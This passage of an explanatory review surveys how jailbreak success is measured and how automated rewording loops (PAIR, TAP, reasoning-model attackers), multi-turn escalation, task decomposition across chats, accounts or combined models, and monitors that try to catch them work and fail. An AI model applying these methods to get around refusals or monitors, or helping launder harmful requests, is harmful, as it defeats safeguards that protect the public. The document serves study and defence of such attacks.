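*reported rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly accepted*

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each comply with half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the reported rate is 46%, 14 points lower even though the systems are equally safe.

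Nguyen and colleagues recommend against using the same judge to steer a search and produce the final score. Golchin and Wetter used GPT-5.1 for both. Because they counted only usable answers, their rates should be less inflated by empty or partial answers than rates based on phrase matching, but a second, independent judge would make them easier to trust.

No standard adjustment can correct all the reported rates. A stricter judge cut the success rate for translated requests from 96% to about 3%, but only halved the rate for repeated requests.

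### The jailbreak tax

Even a judge that reads carefully may not know whether a harmful answer is correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by forbidding harmless questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school maths or multiple-choice biology, either by instruction or by further training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers. The loss of accuracy is the "jailbreak tax":

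*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy*

Refusals don't affect the jailbreak tax, because accuracy after the jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model answered. If a model's accuracy falls from its normal 90% to 45% after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved about 94% of the GSM8K maths problems. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the prompts, it lost more than 90% of that accuracy, leaving fewer than one answer in ten correct. Other methods, including retraining the model and showing it many examples of answered questions, barely reduced accuracy. A method's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. The larger Llama 3.1 405B did not generally lose less than the 70B version, and harder maths problems did not consistently lead to larger losses.

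For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training. They rewrote maths problems to be about sinister subjects, such as bombs instead of apples, and Claude refused 93% of them. Two methods that use a second model to rewrite prompts then got answers more than 99% of the time. The tax reached 26% across the methods tested. At that level, a method that nearly always gets an answer would still deliver about three-quarters of the correct answers the model could have given.

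Souly and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's scores the most.

So the success rate greatly overstates how useful the answers are for some methods, but hardly does for others. These experiments used models from 2024, and newer models may handle convoluted prompts better. Also, one changed number ruins a maths answer, while a general explanation can still be useful with a few errors.

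### When the reworded request asks for something else

Some of that lost accuracy may come from drift, where a reworded request no longer asks for the same thing. Suppose a student has to find the dimensions of a particular garden for homework, and a rewriter model turns this into a question about how to find the sides of a rectangle in general. The tutor can answer that without breaking its rule. A judge who sees only the new question and the reply may record a success, even though the student still doesn't have the dimensions. StrongREJECT's scorer takes the original request as input, so it may detect the drift.

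Nikolić and colleagues took two precautions against drift. They told the rewriter models to leave the question alone and change only the text around it. They also made a harmless version, about unicorns and magic potions, of each maths problem about a sinister subject such as bombs, and kept only the problems whose harmless version the model solved. If the model then failed the sinister version, the cause was probably not a garbled question or an odd subject.

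Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) use a continuous score instead of just pass or fail, and it includes how close the reworded request is in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1. Measures like this usually convert both texts into lists of numbers and compare them, which is quick but imprecise. Changing the garden's area from 40 to 48 square metres would barely affect the similarity, even though it changes the answer. A faithful rewording that uses very different vocabulary could score lower. Similarity can flag a request that is no longer about the same subject, but checking whether the reply answers the original question is a better test.

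### Before comparing two rates

A reader should check:

- whether both tests used the same requests, and how often the models answered them without any rewording
- how many attempts each request got, and whether the original wording got as many
- who or what judged the replies, whether the judge saw the original request, and how well it agreed with people on similar answers
- whether partial answers counted
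- whether anyone tested the answers for accuracy
- which versions of the models were running, and with which safeguards

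## How well does it work to have one model reword requests for another?

Researchers first had one model write prompts for another to test models before release. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a DeepMind chatbot reply offensively. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Until then, people had mostly done this by hand, which limits the number and variety of tests. The researchers instead had a language model write half a million questions, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

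They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a question drew an offensive reply. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word. Repeatedly targeting one weakness can prove that a fault exists, but it is much less useful for finding other faults.

In that test, any offensive reply counted as a success, whatever the question. Prompt laundering is harder because it succeeds only if the model answers the particular request it refused.

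### The loop of rewriter, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a rewording loop that much of the later work builds on. In the homework example, the rewriter would use each failed wording, the tutor's reply and the judge's score to propose the next wording. Only the rewriter keeps a history of the attempts, so the tutor receives each wording with no record of the earlier ones.

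The search ends when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out, so the judge's mistakes affect the search as well as the final count. The judge might wrongly accept a general explanation of how to find the sides of a rectangle, which would stop the search before the student has the dimensions. If it wrongly rejects a reply containing "5 by 8", the search continues even though the program already has the answer.

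There are far too many possible wordings to try them all, so the program has to divide its budget between starting afresh and improving on what it has:

*maximum queries = number of separate searches × rounds in each search*

Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate searches per request, each with three rounds, for at most 90 queries. When they used the open model Mixtral to reword 100 harmful requests, the success rate was 88% on Vicuna, 73% on Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. It was 4% on Llama 2, 3% on Claude Instant 1.2 and zero on Claude 2.1. Successful searches on GPT-4 took 24 queries on average. On Vicuna, a success took about half a minute and cost around three cents.

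Their judge, Llama Guard, missed 47% of real successes and wrongly accepted 7% of failures when checked against human labels. If false positives occurred independently at that rate, almost every request would have been counted as a success within 90 attempts. Llama Guard recorded no successes for Claude 2.1, which suggests that it hardly ever misclassified flat refusals, although it may have misclassified muddled or partial replies from other models.

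Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned the loop into a branching search called TAP. In each of up to ten rounds, the rewriter produces four variations of every wording still in play. As a check against drift, a second model removes variations that no longer ask for the original thing. The target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring variations go on to the next round. In the homework example, the second model would remove a variation about rectangles in general before it reached the tutor.

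The table compares TAP with PAIR on 50 requests, with Vicuna as the rewriter and GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages per request.

| Target | TAP success | TAP queries | PAIR success | PAIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

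PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 is 12 points higher here than in Chao and colleagues' test, which used different requests, a different judge and a different version of GPT-4. TAP succeeded much more often than PAIR on most of the targets, but neither method succeeded often on Llama 2. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP used about twice as many queries as PAIR.

### Feedback and blind retries

More attempts raise the success rate even if nothing is learned from them, so feedback is useful only if it produces more successes from the same number of attempts. PAIR's results were not very encouraging on this. On Vicuna, most successes came in the first or second round of a search, and further rounds added less and less. In searches of more than 50 rounds, the success rate fell because the rewriter got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's success on Vicuna evidently came from running 30 separate searches.

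TAP's success also depends on which attempts the search builds on. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the branching, so that the rewriter produced one variation at a time, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated this simpler search 40 times per request and used more queries overall. Removing the check for off-topic wordings cut success to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries, since off-topic wordings could crowd out the useful ones.

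OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tested the same attacking model against a GPT-5-series model with independent attempts and with attempts where the attacker saw the results of its earlier ones, using the same number of queries for each. The task closely resembled the student's, since the attacker had to get the target to break an instruction from higher in the chain of command. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw those results, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased.

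Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Red-TTT*, retrained the attacking model during the search on each request. With 120 samples per request, the average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for picking the best of 120 samples from an attacker that was not retrained.

So feedback does help. PAIR's contrary result on Vicuna probably arose because Vicuna complied so easily that few searches lasted long enough for feedback to matter.

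### Commercial and reasoning models as rewriters

PAIR and TAP mostly used small open models that rarely refused requests as their rewriters. More capable commercial models usually decline to help jailbreak another model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, found that it was easier to get past this refusal than to get models to answer harmful requests directly. The method the researchers developed on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked on ten of the twelve other models they tried.

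These rewriters worked in cycles, each time planning an approach, holding a short conversation with the target, and then reviewing the failure with the help of a judge's comments. For each of 200 requests from HarmBench, a rewriter had up to ten cycles to try its own ideas, and then up to ten more with each of eight strategies written by experienced human testers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually succeeded on 97.5% of the requests against GPT-4o, about as well as the human testers did. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best result was 60.5%, by OpenAI's o3. No rewriter succeeded against GPT-4o in its first cycle, before it had any feedback.

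Kritz and colleagues first let the rewriters judge their own work, but the models rated far too many attempts as successful. The final version used GPT-4o as the judge during the search and o3 to check the successes afterwards. Using a separate model for the final check was sensible, but o3 was also one of the rewriters, so it was checking its own best result.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used a much simpler setup. They gave four reasoning models one set of instructions and a harmful request, then had each hold a ten-turn conversation with the target. Nobody supervised the conversations or supplied new strategies during them. The study covered nine targets and 70 requests. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 scored every reply from 0 to 5, although Grok 3 was also a target and Gemini 2.5 Flash was both a target and a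 rewriter. Only a 5, meaning detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The study is best known for its overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got a top score in at least one conversation. With four rewriters and nine targets, each request went through 36 conversations and up to 360 replies, so the figure doesn't measure how well any one rewriter did against any one target.

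The results vary widely by rewriter and by target. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. At least one of the four rewriters got a top-scoring answer from DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, from GPT-4o on 61% and from Claude 4 Sonnet on under 3%. For a developer choosing between these targets, the figures for each target are much more useful than the 97%.

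Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) argue that reasoning ability is essential to this kind of attack. For the journal version of their paper, in *Nature Communications*, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering. Only four of the 900 replies it drew (0.4%) got the top score. In the main experiment, the share with the top score ranged from 2.3% of replies on drugs to 7.9% on cybercrime.

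That is a real difference, but it comes from one non-reasoning model and a small random subset of the requests. Kritz and colleagues found that non-reasoning models could also be strong rewriters once they had good strategies from human testers. Even the reasoning models mostly used tactics that Hagendorff and colleagues had suggested in their instructions. Reasoning may help a model more with carrying out a plan than with inventing one.

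### Does a stronger rewriter help?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of rewriter and target models. They used four methods, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each. They measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The rewriters were 22 open models that the researchers had retrained to stop refusing, so that unwillingness wouldn't be mistaken for lack of skill.

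Better exam scores went with more success as a rewriter and more resistance as a target. What best predicted the outcome for a given pair was the gap between the two. To measure it, the researchers converted each score, written as a proportion *p*, with the logit function, which spreads out differences near 0 and 1:

*logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))*

*gap = logit(rewriter's exam score) − logit(target's exam score)*

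They fitted a separate line for each target. The typical line, which they used for forecasting, was:

*logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79*

If the two models score the same on the exam, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the rewriter scores 80% and the target scores 62%, the predicted rate is about 68%. If those two models swap roles, it drops to 9%.

A rewriter that never improves should become steadily less effective as new targets come out. Panfilov and colleagues expect the same to happen to human testers, whom they assume would score 89.8% on the exam. A model already in use doesn't improve either, so it can become easier to jailbreak as stronger open models give people better rewriters to use against it. The researchers recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. If rewriters and targets improve at the same pace, the formula predicts no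 change in how effective the rewriters are.

Exam scores are a crude measure of how well a model is defended. Four early Llama models resisted far better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, but later Llama models followed the general trend. Scores on the social-science parts of the exam predicted a rewriter's success better than scores on science and maths. The researchers suspect that this is because persuasion depends on understanding people, but they note that a correlation can't establish this. General ability isn't always enough to make a model a good rewriter. Qwen3 235B did badly in Hagendorff and colleagues' study largely because it kept telling the target what it was trying to do.

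Panfilov and colleagues found that changing the judge inside PAIR had little effect on the success rate when they checked all 25 attempts afterwards. A better judge was better at picking out the most promising attempt, but it didn't lead the rewriter to write better prompts. This raises some doubt about how much PAIR's rewriters learn from the judge's score, as opposed to the target's reply.

Training a model specifically to reword requests can matter more than its general ability. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) compared small rewriters that had one attempt at each of 200 AdvBench requests. The target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the requests in their original wording and 12% when Llama 3 8B reworded them without special training. The rate reached 81% with a version of Mistral 7B that Ntais trained on 529 pairs of harmful requests and successful rewordings.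 Ntais also reports 45.2% for prompts written by people, but that isn't a whole number of requests out of 200, so it probably comes from a different set.

Mistral 7B is much weaker than GPT-OSS-20B, so the capability-gap formula would have predicted a low rate. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their curve might not hold for specially trained rewriters, but they also noted that such rewriters often do poorly against newer targets. The same 200 rewordings worked 79.5% of the time on Llama 3 and 66.5% on GPT-4, but only 33% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Llama 3 figure includes answers that a filter removed after the model had written them. Ntais counted these because a user might be able to read them first.

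The test behind the 81% also favored the rewriter, because Ntais had selected training examples that worked on the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. Many of those examples also came from the same collection as the test requests, AdvBench, which has many near-duplicates, so some of the 200 test requests were probably very similar to ones the rewriter had trained on.

The 12% result isn't necessarily typical of untrained rewriters. In Golchin and Wetter's tests, GPT-5.1 had only eight examples to work from, and its first rewording succeeded on roughly 80% to 90% of requests. The two studies used different targets and judges, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a capable model with a few good examples can apparently do much of what a small model needs special training to do.

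### Rewriters that refuse

A model's own safety training can make it worse at rewording harmful requests for another model. When Chao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to reword requests for Vicuna, it succeeded on 69% of them, compared with 88% when Mixtral did the rewording and 78% when Vicuna did it. They attributed GPT-3.5's lower rate partly to its safety training and partly to its trouble with the required format. Ntais tried to train Llama 3 8B to do the same rewording job as Mistral 7B and failed completely, apparently because of Llama's existing safety training.

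Refusals can also come partway through. Kritz and colleagues couldn't use two models. Even when the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed to help, it often went back to refusing a few messages later, and DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood its task as answering the harmful request itself. Other models also changed course, which the researchers call "regret", but o3 tended to do so after the target had already replied, when it made little difference. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 did understand the role, but it sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, when the harmful answer was already in the conversation.

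A refusal by the rewriter is therefore a real obstacle, but people can often avoid it by choosing an open model with weak safeguards or retraining one, as Panfilov and colleagues did. The companies that run the most capable closed models have more control, because users can't retrain those models freely. If those models consistently refuse, people who want to launder prompts have to use less capable rewriters, which the capability-gap results suggest will do worse against the best-defended targets. So it is worth training models to refuse to reword harmful requests, even though this can't stop everyone.

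### Testing models before release

Developers can run the same loop on their own models and train on the results. OpenAI has done this on a large scale with GPT-Red, an attacking model that it trains alongside the models it attacks. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure without breaking the rules of the exercise. The defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still complete their original task, so they can't do well by refusing everything.

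As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses, which then become training material for the defenders. Wallace and colleagues train the attacker against a varied group of defenders so that it doesn't just learn one defender's quirks, and they want it to produce many kinds of attack for the same goal. That variety is hard to achieve, as Perez and colleagues' model showed when it overused one word. OpenAI has used successive versions of the attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2, and it used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs of this type for ordinary models.

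GPT-Red is mainly for prompt injection, though OpenAI also uses it on jailbreaks by users. Its results are therefore better evidence that the loop is useful for testing than that any particular model resists rewording. In a set of injection scenarios it hadn't trained on, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human testers had.

Human testers still find attacks that automated searches miss. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people discovered the trick of rewording requests in the past tense, and that automated methods tend not to find it on their own. Such tricks often work on many models, so a developer that tests only with its own attacking model could release a model with a weakness that outsiders already know about.

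## What changes when a request is spread over several messages or models?

Every rewording described so far puts the whole request in one message. A person can also split a request so that no message contains all of it. The student with the garden problem could open three separate chats with the maths tutor and ask how to write "3 metres longer than it is wide" in algebra, how to multiply out w(w + 3), and how to factorise w² + 3w − 40. These are ordinary questions that a tutor should answer. Together, the answers show that the garden is 5 metres wide.

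A safeguard that checks one message at a time will miss this, however accurate it is, because the purpose is clear only from the messages together. Blocking the individual parts would also block other students who ask the same things for good reasons. Many tests also cover only single messages. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of malicious coding requests and found that ten contain only single messages.

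### Gradual escalation in one conversation

The student could also stay in one chat and ask for a hint, then bigger hints, until they add up to a full solution. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced a jailbreak that works this way, called Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts on a harmless related topic and builds on the target model's own replies. They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in people, which is close to the commitment technique Meincke and colleagues tested. When Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tried Crescendo on seven models in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, the share of restricted questions answered correctly rose for every model, by 8 to 38 percentage points. According to *TRACE* (2026), near-perfect success has been reported for newer methods that work over several messages.

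In this case the target model receives the whole conversation, so missing context can't explain the failure. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that, because no single step looks harmful, the model's internal state stays close to the one that harmless requests produce. *SoK* (2026) found that success depended more on how deliberately the user organised the steps than on how long the conversation was.

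### Dividing a task into harmless parts

Researchers call the three-chat approach a decomposition attack. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) wrote 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that act through tools such as databases and messaging systems) and had GPT-4o split each into about six parts. The strongest agents refused most of the tasks when given them whole, but refused far fewer of the parts. Three screening models, given each part alone, labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. That figure is high partly because the researchers designed the tasks to split into parts that look harmless.

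Putting sub-tasks in separate chats can raise the success rate more than spreading them over one conversation. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same sub-tasks in three ways. They counted an attempt as a success if the combined results had at least half the components of the harmful product. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the sub-tasks, 26% when they came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. The test covered only two harmful goals, and for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the split made no meaningful difference.

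### Combining models that are each safe

Suppose the student has a second chatbot that will do anyone's homework but is bad at algebra. The tutor won't do the homework, but it can fully solve a practice problem about a different garden. The student pastes that worked solution into the second chatbot and asks it to repeat the steps with the homework numbers, which gets the homework done without the tutor breaking its rule.

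Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this division of labour in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. A capable model that refuses harmful requests did the hard but harmless parts of each task, and a weak model that rarely refuses did the easy but harmful parts. The tasks were to produce code with a deliberate security flaw, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets. On 300 coding cases, with GPT-4 as judge, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, Opus never succeeded. Llama alone managed about 3%, even when it worked in the same two steps, so the gain came from combining the models.

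The gain depended on which weak model was used. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, while Llama 2 13B reached only 4% because it couldn't reliably do even its own part.

Opus and Llama 2 70B would each have passed a safety test on their own, Opus because it refuses the task and Llama because it tries and fails. Neither test would have covered what happens when one model's harmless output becomes the other's starting material. Better refusal training wouldn't have helped, because Opus did nothing that it should have refused. A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because another company may release a model that can do the rest of the task. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing a model in combination with others for as long as it is in use.

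A weak model can also direct stronger ones. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B a set of hard cybersecurity exercises. It solved none by itself, but it solved 37% to 40% when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each received only a narrow piece of the work.

### How much splitting helps

The 2025 benchmark from Brown and colleagues measures what a strong model adds for someone who already has a weak one:

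*misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone*

Measuring this requires questions that safety-trained models refuse, that weak models get wrong, and that strong models without safety training can answer. About 1% of the machine-written candidates qualified, which left 50 multiple-choice biology questions. The table shows the percentage answered correctly, with up to twelve calls to the strong model per question. In the last column, a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, split each question and assembled the answer.

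| Strong model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 65.3% | 74.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 50.6% |

Splitting had its largest advantage over Crescendo on GPT-5, which almost never answered directly. But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because a refusal scores zero while a weak model can get some answers right by guessing. The proper baseline is the weak model's near-chance score. The answer key is also only what several strong models agreed on.

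Splitting a request gets around refusals, but it lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model was willing to answer. Some of the jailbreaks that Nikolić and colleagues tested also made answers worse.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

The simplest defence is to have a monitor check the whole conversation rather than only the latest message. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a separate model to read the dialogue and warn the target model of hidden intent. This cut the attack success rate by 51.2%.

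Rereading the whole conversation at each turn takes a lot of computation, so Albrethsen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, instead used a recurrent neural network, which carries a compact running record from one message to the next. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two open screening models. (F1 combines recall, the share of attacks caught, with precision, the share of alarms that are correct.) The check took less than 20 milliseconds on a modest graphics chip.

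Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed another lightweight monitor in 2025, which tracks a user's requests through a session. All of these monitors can catch a student who asks for too many hints, but one that keeps no record between chats can't take the earlier requests into account when the student opens a new chat.

### Monitors that follow an account

A service has to keep some record of each user to catch requests spread over separate chats. In the 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues first measured how well a detector does without such a record. They used AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split requests. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

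One detection method keeps the 30 most suspicious prompts from each user's history and has a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, which a user can push out of the record with harmless questions. But false positives rose considerably when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's traffic.

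Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman built, keeps a checklist for each user instead of a set of messages. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a model reads the assistant's replies and ticks any component they contain. The ticks stay on the user's record, and the system flags the user once the ticks cover a set share of the components for any one attack. A teacher could similarly list the four steps of the garden solution and step in when the tutor has given a student three of them, even in separate chats. Magnet ignores what users say about their purpose, so reframing a request helps only if it also changes the answer.

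On 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Reviewing a user's 20 most suspicious messages together caught 72.0%, and a third method, Magnet, caught 75.0%. When the researchers flooded the history with 25 copies of one session, the 20-message method's recall fell to 43%, compared with 66% for Magnet. Magnet can't detect an attack that no expert has listed.

About 95% of Magnet's alarms were correct, but that share depends on how common attacks are. If half the test cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged nearly 4% of the harmless ones. At the same error rates, a service with 100 attackers among 100,000 users would catch 75 attackers and wrongly flag about 3,600 other users. That may be acceptable if the service only reviews flagged accounts, but not if it closes them.

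### Monitors that compare accounts

A user can avoid an account-level record by opening more accounts. Brown and colleagues therefore built a monitor in 2026 that compares conversations across all users. It gives each request a suspicion score, then groups the conversation with earlier ones that are similar in meaning. When enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Few requests reach this step, so about 99% of traffic had almost no added delay.

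With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which scored each conversation separately, caught 75% with a similar number of false positives. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, and each interrupted about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The improvement is moderate, and the researchers report that it shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large.

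Six people with full access to the monitor's workings then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attempt across sessions and accounts. Repeated rewording is therefore riskier for an attacker, since a monitor that groups similar requests can use each failed attempt as evidence. But honest users' retries look similar, so telling them apart from attacks still requires judgement.

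Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used no account information in *TwinGate*. They trained a small model to represent the parts of one harmful task as similar to each other, even when their wording has little in common, and as different from harmless requests. TwinGate blocks a new request if its representation is close to that of an earlier one, unless the new request nearly repeats one the system has already allowed. Running on four data-centre graphics chips, it interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had already received one or two answers.

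### Accounts that a service can't link

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of TwinGate's developers, soon showed how much that result depended on the harmless traffic in the test. The paper pairs 91 harmful programming tasks with 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the same parts. A defence could block at most 1% of those matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within these limits, adapted versions of TwinGate and of the 2026 cross-account monitor stopped no attacks in the main test. The best defence, based on Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor, let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

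Several defences distinguished the parts of an attack from unrelated traffic almost perfectly, so poor recognition did not explain the failures. Even with exact information about which part each request supplied, a defence would have had to block 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack.

The missing information is who ends up with the answers. If three accounts ask the tutor the three garden questions, they may belong to one student or to three, and the tutor's logs are identical either way. When nothing else distinguishes the attacker, and each part gets one attempt, the researchers proved that a service can do no better than:

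*lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D*

For a single task, *D* is the number of harmless requests for the part that the fewest other people want, and *B* is the average number of harmless requests the service is willing to block. If 20 other students want to factorise the same expression and the school will tolerate two wrongful blocks, the tutor can stop the cheating student at most 10% of the time.

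A service can stop attacks while blocking far fewer harmless requests if it recognises its regular users. When harmless requests came from established accounts and attacks from new ones, a rule against unfamiliar accounts could stop every single-attempt attack by blocking about 0.8% of matching harmless requests. When every account looked new, the service had to block 17.5% of them. Retries removed most of this advantage. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the attack success rate rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

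These tasks are synthetic, and the study doesn't measure how often real users ask for the same parts as an attacker, so the 97.6% is not a forecast. When each attack request had only one matching harmless request, one defence held the attack's success rate on unfamiliar tasks to 40% for a single attempt, but five attempts raised it to 84%. The proof is more general, since it covers any monitor that uses only requests and the account information attached to them. To do better, a service needs other evidence or must make attempts more expensive. Sun and colleagues suggest more reliable links between accounts, payment checks, rate limits and restricted access to tools, all of which somewhat reduce privacy or convenience for honest users.

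Even if a company links related accounts, its logs won't include the parts of a task sent elsewhere. In the division of labour that Jones and colleagues tested, the overtly harmful part can run on an open model on the attacker's computer, where no company keeps a log. Isak and Dressman tested attacks that stayed within one account and one family of models, so Magnet's 75% figure doesn't apply to these cases.

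## How do safeguards judge what a request is for?

A monitor that follows a conversation or an account still has to judge each exchange. It can't observe the user's purpose, so it has to infer it from the text or judge something else, such as how much harm the answer could do. Some early defences asked a model to state what the user wanted, while newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic pay more attention to what the answer contains.

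### Asking a model to state the purpose

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, by Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), describes a defence that gives the model two instructions and needs no extra training. The first is to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The second is to answer with that intention in mind and follow its safety policy. If a student hides the garden problem in a long story about an architect, the maths tutor first has to write that the student wants the garden's dimensions. It can then apply its homework rule to that plain sentence.

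Across eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate fell from about 51% to 2%. The extra step raised GPT-3.5's average time per request from 6.1 to 8.3 seconds and Vicuna 7B's from 10.2 to 17.3. Some models also became less helpful. On a test that compares answers to ordinary requests, Llama 3 8B's win rate fell from 79% to 70%, although Vicuna 13B's rose slightly. Three of the five main kinds of attack were ready-made collections of prompts, which couldn't adapt to the defence. The model also has to read the disguised request to work out its purpose, so a good disguise can mislead the analysis too.

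In *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used a model's reply to infer the request behind it. The target model answers as usual, but the system withholds the answer from the user at first. A second model reads only that answer and guesses what request could have produced it. The system then gives the guessed request to the target model, and if the target refuses it, the user gets a refusal. In the homework example, the second model would see a worked solution ending in "5 by 8" and guess that someone had asked for the garden problem to be solved, with no mention of the architect story.

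The test used PAIR, the automated rewording loop. Backtranslation cut PAIR's success rate from 64% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 6% on Vicuna 13B when PAIR searched for wordings against the unprotected model. When it searched against the protected system, its success rate was 24% on GPT-3.5 and 44% on Vicuna. This second pair of figures better indicates what a persistent person could do.

Backtranslation roughly doubled Vicuna's response time on ordinary prompts, from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second reply after 20 tokens (words or parts of words), which is usually enough to spot a refusal, cut the time to 50 seconds. A wrong guess can make the system refuse a harmless request, so Wang and colleagues ignore guesses that would make the original answer very improbable. Their method can't help if the target model would have answered the plain request.

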